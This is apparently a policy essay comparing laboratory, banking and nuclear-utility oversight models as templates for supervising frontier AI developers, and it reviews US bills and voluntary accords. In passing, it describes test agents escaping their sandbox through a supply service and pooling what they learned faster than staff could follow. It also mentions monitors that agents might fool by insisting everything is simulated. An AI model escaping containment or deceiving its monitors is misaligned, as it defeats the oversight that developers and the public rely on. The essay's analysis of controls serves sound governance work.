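In 2022 Schuett found no public sign that AI developers used the three lines model, although the big technology companies did have internal auditors. He proposed treating research leads and product managers as the first line, with final responsibility resting on the executives in charge of research or products. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued for the third line, internal auditors, who could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. That reporting channel would matter to the employees who took their worries to Axios, because auditors report to the board and not to the executives. Schuett concedes that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that audits only help if the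 auditors can recognise a bad practice.

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary but leaves room for later regulation, and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The signatories adopted the parts of the bank model that a company can run or hire for itself, but left out the examiner. A supervisor can step in when a bank ignores its auditors, whereas a company that does so faces no legal penalty under the accord.

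State law goes further. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says California trusts companies to design their own safety practices but gives public bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has provided for a registry of auditors.

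As Schuett explains, an auditor compares something with criteria that already exist. A financial auditor can use a published accounting standard, but no equivalent standard describes a safe frontier model. Until one exists, an auditor can mostly check whether a developer has kept its own promises, and a developer that promises little will pass easily. Auditors' conflicts of interest also matter. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, until Enron collapsed in 2001. A registry can help exclude auditors who are unqualified or have conflicts of interest, but it cannot supply the missing standard.

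People who can do the work are also in short supply. The Carnegie report concludes that California needs to become better able to evaluate models. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. Audits that begin in 2028 will cover models much more capable than today's.

### Line managers or independent overseers

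ISM makes the manager who orders the work responsible for its safety. The bank model does too, since Schuett describes the first line as ultimately responsible for risk. The two models differ in the safeguards they add in case the manager is wrong.

In the earlier example of fifty agents trying to break into practice machines, ISM leaves the decision to run the test to the team leader. She may know that somebody rebuilt the sandbox last week, which a risk officer in another department might never hear about. If an agent gets out, she cannot excuse herself by saying that the safety department approved the test. ISM therefore gives responsibility to the people who know the work, and lets whoever notices a problem act on it at once.

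Under the bank model, a risk officer outside her team would also have to agree, and an auditor would later check a sample of such tests. This protects against a leader who knows the danger but has a launch date to meet. It also gives the board information from someone other than the managers it oversees. The extra approval causes delay, and each side may assume that the other has checked the sandbox.

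ISM relies on conditions that an AI developer lacks. The Department of Energy oversees its laboratories, and their managers have no sales targets. A developer that adopted line responsibility alone would leave safety decisions to the people under the most commercial pressure. Independent risk staff would partly make up for this if their pay did not depend on the launch and they could refuse a test. They would also need to understand the work well enough to know when to refuse, which probably means hiring them from the research teams they will oversee.

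## The nuclear utility model: licences, peer review and shared interest

American nuclear safety depends on a government regulator, which licenses each company and can forbid a plant to run, and an industry body, which inspects and rates plants. Utilities lend one another engineers for these inspections, so the reviewers understand the work. An engineer from a plant in Georgia might spend two weeks inspecting one in Illinois, and an engineer from Illinois might later help inspect the Georgia plant.

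### The licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency separate from the Department of Energy, licenses a particular reactor design at a particular site. The burden of proof is on the applicant to show that the plant will be safe. For example, the applicant must show by calculation that if the largest cooling pipe broke, emergency cooling would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius), even if one safety component failed at the same time.

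The licence also sets conditions for running the plant. If an emergency diesel generator breaks, operators typically have 72 hours to restore it or must shut the reactor down. They may make small changes to the plant without approval from the NRC, but need it for any change that would more than minimally raise the chance of an accident. NRC inspectors work at every plant throughout the year.

An AI developer could adopt the shutdown rule almost unchanged. For example, if live monitoring of a hacking test fails, staff might have ten minutes to restore it before they must end the test. The rule works at a reactor because operators can tell when a generator is broken and because the company agreed on the response before anyone was under pressure to keep going, and a developer can meet both conditions.

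The safety analysis is much harder to copy. Engineers can calculate reactor temperatures after a pipe breaks because they understand how water, steel and uranium behave. Nobody can calculate what an AI agent will do after it finds a flaw in its sandbox. Nuclear engineers call the full argument for a design's safety a safety case, and researchers have begun adapting the idea to frontier AI. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025), which looks at AI inside nuclear plants, predicts that it will be difficult to reach the certainty the nuclear industry requires with traditional safety cases.

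Speed is another obstacle. Nuclear development often takes ten to twenty years, according to AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*, but an AI model could be obsolete before even a one-year review ended.

The older form of nuclear licensing suggests when a regulator should review an AI model. A company needed one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. The AI equivalent would be one permit before a large training run and another before internal use. A licence required only for release would come too late, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

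### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at a reactor on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve that had opened to reduce the pressure then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They misread the other instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

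Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling, but they realised their mistake in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned his colleagues that it could happen again, but nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island.

In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to make sure that such warnings reached every plant. About every two years an INPO team, including staff from other utilities, spends around two weeks at a plant watching people work. It gives the plant a confidential rating from 1, the best, to 5. INPO also circulates lessons from plants worldwide and accredits training programmes, and the NRC relies on that accreditation. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an E&E News report,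 quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

### Why the ratings matter

INPO membership is voluntary, yet every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, partly because of insurance. Utilities insure their plants with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. As Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a utility must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections affect the utility's premium.

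Chief executives also pressure one another. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes annual meetings where they learn each plant's rating. An executive whose plant rates badly has to face peers whose own business it endangers.

Peer pressure was not enough at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised its management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut. By Trout's account, which draws on Rees, INPO then forced out the owner's two top executives by passing damaging information to the NRC. INPO could do this only because the company feared its regulator.

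In 1975 Congress required all nuclear operators to contribute if an accident cost more than the responsible operator's own insurance could cover. This gave every utility a financial stake in the others' safety, but that stake alone did not make them police one another. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

### Does INPO make plants safer?

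Plants have improved since 1979. The average American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the mid-1990s. Reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced around 90 per cent since the early 2000s. Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

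INPO's share of the improvement is hard to establish. Every utility joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The NRC tightened its rules in the same years, and operators gained experience that would have helped them anyway.

The absence of another meltdown is also weak evidence, as years without an AI catastrophe would be. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years (each is one reactor operating for one year) since Three Mile Island. If the risk of a meltdown were 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year, the chance of having none in that time would be only about 5 per cent, but it would be 64 per cent at a risk of 1 in 10,000 and 96 per cent at 1 in 100,000.

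Both layers failed at Davis-Besse in 2002. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel on top of the reactor, leaving a liner less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had detected the damage. Workers found it during repairs, after the owner had persuaded the NRC to allow a delay to an inspection.

### Do INPO's conditions hold for AI developers?

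In 1979 most utilities were regional monopolies with state-controlled prices. A utility in Ohio lost no customers when a plant in Georgia ran better, so it could help that plant without hurting its own business.

This condition may matter less than it seems, because INPO kept working after its members began to compete. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that compete to sell power. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that competition and mergers were associated with a 10 per cent improvement in operating performance. Catherine Hausman's 2014 study compared reactors before and after the sales and found that safety did not get worse and by some measures improved. But those companies all sell the same electricity, so none can win customers by offering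 a better kind. An AI developer can win them by releasing a better model first, which gives the firms in the earlier two-firm example a reason to rush. INPO had also been working for almost twenty years before its members began to compete, whereas AI developers would have to set up their body while already competing.

American reactors are of two basic types. Individual plants differ a good deal, but most have run for decades, so a lesson about a valve stays useful for decades too. Lessons about how a particular AI model behaves may last only months. Lessons about test environments should last longer, because any developer can leave an internet connection open by mistake, whichever model it is testing.

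An accident at one nuclear plant can damage the whole industry. In a Live Science opinion article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj cites a fall in public support for nuclear power from 69 to 46 per cent around the time of Three Mile Island. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for years. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned that one large AI disaster could likewise damage the whole AI industry.

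This holds in part for AI developers. A disaster could bring strict rules for everyone, but after a smaller accident, customers who lose trust in one company can switch to another the same day. When the government objected to Claude Fable 5, its order covered only Anthropic's models. A developer might therefore expect to gain from a rival's moderate accident and fear only a catastrophic one.

Fear of shared reputational damage can also lead companies to hide problems. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge. According to Trout, the companies suddenly settled because other plant owners wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

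Trout adds that even developers with good intentions need to consult one another. Suppose ten companies could each release a dangerous model, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is about 40 per cent. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If the companies compared their evidence first, those with doubts could warn any that had misjudged the model.

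A nuclear utility gains nothing by hiding a better way to maintain pumps, so it has little to lose when engineers from other utilities inspect its plants. An AI developer's training methods may be its most valuable property, so it would be unlikely to accept a two-week inspection by a competitor's engineers, and the government would have reason to object to some of the inspectors. INPO's method of peer inspection therefore fails for AI developers unless the inspectors come from outside competing companies. Some safety information is still worth sharing, such as a new jailbreak that works on every developer's models.

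AI developers also lack the pressure that insurers and a regulator put on nuclear utilities. The September accord at the White House commits its signatories to meet regularly and develop standards, but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it puts no federal agency in charge. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that a market for AI insurance is only emerging and that some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses. Trout works for a company in that market, so he has an interest in its growth. Without such a market, however, insurers cannot make membership of a safety body a condition of cover.

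### Reactor start-ups as a test

Nuclear power now has companies more like AI developers. The Department of Energy is running a pilot programme for new kinds of reactor, and President Trump set a goal of starting some of them by 4 July 2026. The department can authorise these test reactors without an NRC licence. Many of the firms in the programme are young, compete for investors and customers, and have proprietary designs to protect.

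In April 2026 Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in the pilot, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026, so the number may have risen since. Aalo Atomics thought it was "too early" to commit fully because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. Deep Fission and Last Energy left open the possibility of joining, and the other four either did not address membership or did not reply.

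This suggests that companies competing on new designs are slow to join a voluntary safety body, even one with a strong reputation. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that such businesses question anything that doesn't directly add to their profits, and that newcomers have not yet seen INPO's benefits.

The firms' youth may explain the low number just as well as competition does. Most of them had no plant to inspect, and INPO had built its methods around large conventional reactors. INPO's supplier programme already had 11 companies, including newcomers such as TerraPower and X-energy, and INPO was talking to a dozen more. Frontier AI developers are no longer that new, since they already have models in use and accidents to learn from.

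Nieh justified the NRC's plan to cut the number of inspections partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture. That argument is reasonable for utilities that INPO inspects, but it would not cover a start-up outside INPO. A government that relaxed its supervision of AI because the companies had formed a safety body would need to check which companies had joined.

### An INPO for AI

Bhardwaj's case for an AI equivalent of INPO starts with the risk that a serious accident at one reckless firm could discredit the whole industry. He thinks firms can act sooner than governments, though he still considers government regulation essential. He concedes that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms and that a power plant is harder to hide than model weights. An AI inspector could therefore review every model a company discloses and still miss one it has hidden.

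Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw lessons from aviation as well as nuclear power. They think voluntary bodies can use companies' expertise to address new risks without overburdening the companies. Two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, so they don't expect companies to manage alone. Several of the works that Hatz reviews go further and propose a single outside body with a clear mandate to audit developers or respond to incidents.

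AI's closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the developers support. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that its members signed in March 2025. Members share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal models, and dangerous abilities. Recipients may use this information only to improve safety and security.

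| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every US utility with a nuclear plant | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Shared information | Operating experience from plants worldwide | Flaws, threats and dangerous abilities |
| Inspections | A team visits about every two years | None described |
| Ratings | 1 to 5, known to other chief executives | None described |
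| Pressure on a weak member | Premiums, fellow executives, the NRC | None described |

The Frontier Model Forum says that information sharing has led to concrete improvements at its members, but gives no examples. It also warns that companies will share less if doing so obliges them to report to a regulator. INPO keeps its ratings confidential for a similar reason, but it made an exception at Peach Bottom. A body that could never go to a regulator would have no recourse against a member that ignored it.

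Trout sees the Forum as a possible beginning, with "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. The companies may want more, since *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites CNN reporting that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing in September a body that would test advanced models before deployment.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

INPO rests on the belief that a well-run organisation can operate a dangerous system safely for decades. The sociologist Charles Perrow denied this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by Three Mile Island. He was concerned with systems that have two properties. In a *complex* system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one event leads quickly to the next, with little time to step in. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly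 simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a professor who misses a lecture can give it next week. A reactor has both properties. Perrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a complex system, small failures sometimes combine in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before operators understand it.
3. Extra safety devices add complexity, so they create new ways to fail.
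4. Complexity calls for operators who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central control, and no organisation can provide both.
5. So such systems will have serious accidents from time to time, however well people run them.

Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear power. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, objected to the fourth step of his argument. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, and called them *high reliability organisations*. On a carrier, orders normally come from the top, but even a junior sailor who sees something dangerous on the deck can stop a landing. Constant practice lets the crew switch between the two ways of working.

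The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many near-accidents in a system with an excellent reputation. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota saw a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Bad wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned the warning into an order to launch, and pilots were starting down the runway in nuclear-armed aircraft when an officer stopped them. The alarm system, a safety device, had created the danger, as Perrow's third step would predict.

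The safety record alone cannot settle the dispute between Perrow and the Berkeley researchers, because Perrow expected accidents to be rare. Decades without a meltdown support the Berkeley view, though Perrow can point to the hole in the Davis-Besse reactor.

OpenAI's July attack looks like the kind of accident Perrow described. The agents escaped through a service meant to supply their sandboxes, and they pooled what they learned faster than staff could follow. But a developer can loosen the coupling in a test much more easily than a utility can in a power station. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and a city needs the reactor's electricity, whereas nobody outside the company suffers if a test stops overnight. Developers can run fewer agents, give each sandbox its own software supply and have staff review each stage before the next begins.

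The habits the Berkeley group described, such as letting the most junior person call a halt, are also worth copying. They are less likely to be enough by themselves, because the organisations the group studied knew their equipment extremely well. An aircraft carrier's crew lands the same types of plane thousands of times, while a team testing a new model may have only a few weeks to learn how it behaves.

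## Proposals that combine the three models

No federal agency supervises frontier AI developers as the Federal Reserve supervises banks or the NRC supervises reactors. By early December 2026, members of Congress, companies and advocacy groups had put forward about ten plans to change that, most of which combine elements of laboratory, bank and nuclear oversight. These elements depend on one another in their original systems, but a plan can easily adopt nuclear-style inspections without the licence that inspectors check a plant against.

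### The November framework

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy paper from November that bears no author's or organisation's name, borrows the most openly. It has three parts:

- *A hazard scale.* Within six months, the federal standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. They would copy the department's nuclear categories and the CDC's biosafety levels. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.
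- *Embedded examiners.* Federal examiners, like those at large banks and nuclear plants, would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards while the company was still building.
- *Liability for defence AI.* Companies selling AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to test it independently and disclose known risks. Those that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil penalties.

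The hazard scale is the hardest part to transfer. Nuclear categories are based on doses that can be calculated, and biosafety levels on organisms with stable traits, but nothing comparable links a model's test scores to the damage it could do. The framework calls for checking the levels against real incidents. This could help with cyberattacks and loss of control, since the 2026 break-ins included cases of both. None involved a biological or chemical weapon, so the levels for those weapons would depend on expert judgement.

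Six months is also very little time. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised an OpenAI plan for relying on evaluation methods and measures of loss of control that did not yet exist. The institute expected them to take several years to build, and a hazard scale needs the same methods.

Matching safeguards to levels is easier, because agencies can specify a safeguard without grading a model exactly. For example, they could ban live internet access while training any model above a certain level. OpenAI already follows such a rule, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Agencies could also put a model in the higher level whenever its developer can't show that it belongs in the lower one.

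The framework's examiners would be weaker than the ones they are modelled on. A bank supervisor can restrict a bank's business, and the NRC can shut a plant, but the framework mentions no power to halt training or a release. Its only stated penalties concern defence work. It also limits examiners to national security and keeps them out of "business decisions". The bond purchases that led to Silicon Valley Bank's collapse were a business decision. An examiner at an AI developer would often need to question a launch date, and the company could call that a business matter.

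Another precedent in the framework is the Defense Contract Management Agency, whose staff work inside the factories of military suppliers. The Pentagon can insist on this because it is the customer and its contracts describe what the factory must deliver. An AI developer with millions of other customers could give up the Pentagon's business, so Congress would have to give examiners a legal right of entry.

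The liability proposal addresses a narrower problem. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a military supplier can escape liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of the dangers it knew about. The supplier doesn't have to warn of dangers it merely should have known about, which is probably the gap the framework describes. That gap may be smaller for AI than for helicopters, because nobody can write precise specifications for how a model will behave, and a court might therefore refuse the protection.

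### Evaluators by invitation

Without waiting for federal examiners, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access is much narrower than many safety researchers had expected.

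Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, said that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts its assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

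NRC rules require a nuclear plant to give resident inspectors immediate access equivalent to a regular employee's, and they bar its staff from announcing an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors can therefore see ordinary work and hear from workers the managers would not have chosen. OpenAI's terms allow less of both. An engineer who hasn't told her manager that she fears a sandbox is leaking has little reason to tell an assessor who must involve the company.

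Evaluators also depend on developers for future work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A panel of four experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom has recommended that California license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. If the state assigned auditors, a company could not drop one that displeased it, which would remove the pressure that compromised Enron's auditor.

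Invited evaluators do have the advantage of speed. OpenAI announced its programme about two months after promising it, and federal examiners will take far longer. The evaluators' findings could also show a future agency what to ask for.

### Who could stop a model

Congress has several bills and drafts to choose from. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

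- The *SAFE AI Act*, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use.
- Senator Adam Schiff's *MONITOR Act* would require a licence before release.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised *FRONTIER Act* would set no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it relies on independent organisations to do the checking.

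The *American AI Security Act* would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to review a model before its release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a federal law that would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The key limit, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, is that CAISI would recommend safeguards but not "approve or block deployments".

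| Proposal | Who defines the hazard | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| November framework | Federal agencies | Federal examiners inside the company | Nobody named |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government, through safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Independent organisations | The regulator, by refusing a licence |
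| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Mainly the developer, in its own safety framework | Independent organisations | The government |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce, with defence and intelligence agencies | The NSA | The NSA, if it finishes its review in time |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress, by fixing levels of harm | Outside evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
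| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, through its evaluations | CAISI and outside auditors | Only the developer |
| Evaluators invited by companies | The developer | Organisations the developer accepts | Only the developer |

Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October is more general. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents it as six principles to guide legislation and executive action, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlights the role it gives the government in testing. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the committee and her party takes control of the Senate in January, so her principles may matter more than their lack of detail suggests.

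Anthropic's bill sets the highest bar for stopping a model. The government could act only if it could foresee a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control causing a disaster in the near future that would cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. Only Commerce could seek to suspend the model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Baker Botts points out that no incident disclosed so far has done harm on that scale. To stop OpenAI's testing after the Hugging Face attack, Commerce would have had to argue that the attack foreshadowed something much worse.

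Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved, since the government made it withdraw two models in June over a narrow jailbreak. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticises the government's current review of models for having no published criteria or fixed deadlines, and warns that decisions made this way can depend on relationships and politics. A judge would make officials produce evidence and could issue a temporary order within a day.

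The more important difference is the burden of proof. Under a nuclear licence, the company must show that its plant is safe. Under Anthropic's bill, the government must show that a model is dangerous, using evidence that is mostly on the developer's computers. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring registered evaluators to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. The NRC also has a middle option, which is to order an immediate shutdown and let the company contest it at a hearing afterwards. The SAFE AI Act's emergency halting orders are closer to this than Anthropic's bill is.

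The *AI Kill Switch Act* would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would not have covered that attack, which began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies only to systems offered to other people. Even if the bill had covered the attack, officials might not have learned of it until 23 days after it began, because OpenAI took eight days to notice it and the bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident.

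None of these proposals is law, and AP found no consensus in early December on which ideas could pass. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the incoming Democratic majorities will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat. States are also acting. Newsom's panel wants California to be able to order an emergency shutdown itself, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws.

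### Borrowed controls at each stage of the work

The proposals differ partly because they focus on different stages of AI work. For each stage, the table lists one control from each of the three models and whether that control's transfer condition holds.

| Stage | From laboratories | From banks | From nuclear utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a run | Written limits. *Holds*: staff can count chips, copies and hours | Risk staff who can refuse the plan. *Holds* if their pay doesn't depend on the launch | A permit before work starts. *Partly*: the developer knows the computing power in advance but not the resulting abilities |
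| Training | Start small and review each increase. *Partly*: some abilities appear only at full size | Resident examiners. *Holds only if* a law lets them in and the government can hire experts | Stop when a safety system fails. *Holds*: staff can tell when monitoring is down |
| Testing with safeguards removed | Containment. *Partly*: the agent may find a way out that its builders missed | Stress tests of an escape. *Holds*: staff can time their own response | Several independent barriers. *Partly*: the skill that beats one may beat the others |
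| Internal use | Anyone can stop the work. *Holds* if managers back them | Internal audit. *Partly*: logs exist, but no agreed standard does | An operating permit. *Disputed* |
| Release | Supply only vetted recipients. *Holds* for online services, *fails* for open weights | Compare predictions with results. *Partly*: works for common misuse but not for catastrophes | A licence. *Disputed* |
| After release | Report escapes at once. *Holds* if somebody notices them | Capital to cover losses. *Fails* for catastrophes | Share lessons across the industry. *Partly*: rivals will share jailbreaks but not training methods |

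Three of these controls cause most of the disagreement: the resident examiner during training, the permit for internal use and the licence for release.

Policymakers and advocates disagree about whether examiners should be government employees. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants government examiners first, with accredited private verifiers helping only once there is a market that can resist capture by the companies. The worry about relying on government examiners is that AI companies pay people who understand frontier models so well that the government can't attract enough of them. Examiners who don't understand the work will check paperwork instead, as critics said happened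 at Silicon Valley Bank. The government would face this problem soon after the SAFE AI Act passed, although most of the act's measures would not apply for 18 months.

A permit for internal use would fill the largest gap in the other proposals. Of the three bills that would create a new regulator, only the SAFE AI Act includes tests before internal use, according to Hashim and colleagues. The Hugging Face attack is the best argument for acting before internal use begins. The objection is that nobody can calculate an AI agent's behaviour the way engineers calculate a reactor's.

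A permit could cover the environment a model runs in instead of the model itself. An inspector can check whether someone independent has tried to break out of the sandbox, whether the monitor still raises an alarm when an agent insists that everything is simulated, and how long the last emergency stop took. A developer would need a new permit for a more capable model, because a sandbox that contained the old model might not contain the new one. This would suit training and testing best. Once employees use a model for practical work, it needs access to real systems, and the permit would have to rely more on monitoring and on the model's own behaviour.

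OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. An advisory group may examine the decision and a committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation oversees the process, but both are part of OpenAI. A law could keep these checkpoints and give an outsider the right to refuse approval.

The dispute at the release stage is whether a government that evaluates a model should also be able to forbid its release. An executive order of 2 June lets developers give the government up to 30 days of early access and rules out compulsory licensing. Hashim and colleagues nevertheless think that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. OpenAI's blueprint would limit the government to giving advice. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, supports giving the testing to a civilian agency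 that works mostly in the open, because he fears that secret testing could become a licensing system that Congress never approved.

De Mooy suggests making any review more predictable by publishing the AI abilities that trigger it. Export rules have long published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their own methods secret. Companies would then know when they need a review, though this would not settle what counts as passing.

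A reactor cannot start until the NRC approves it, however long that takes. Under the American AI Security Act, a company could release its model if the government missed its review deadline. This protects developers from delay, but an understaffed agency would approve models by default, including those that take longest to test, whose dangers are often the hardest to measure.
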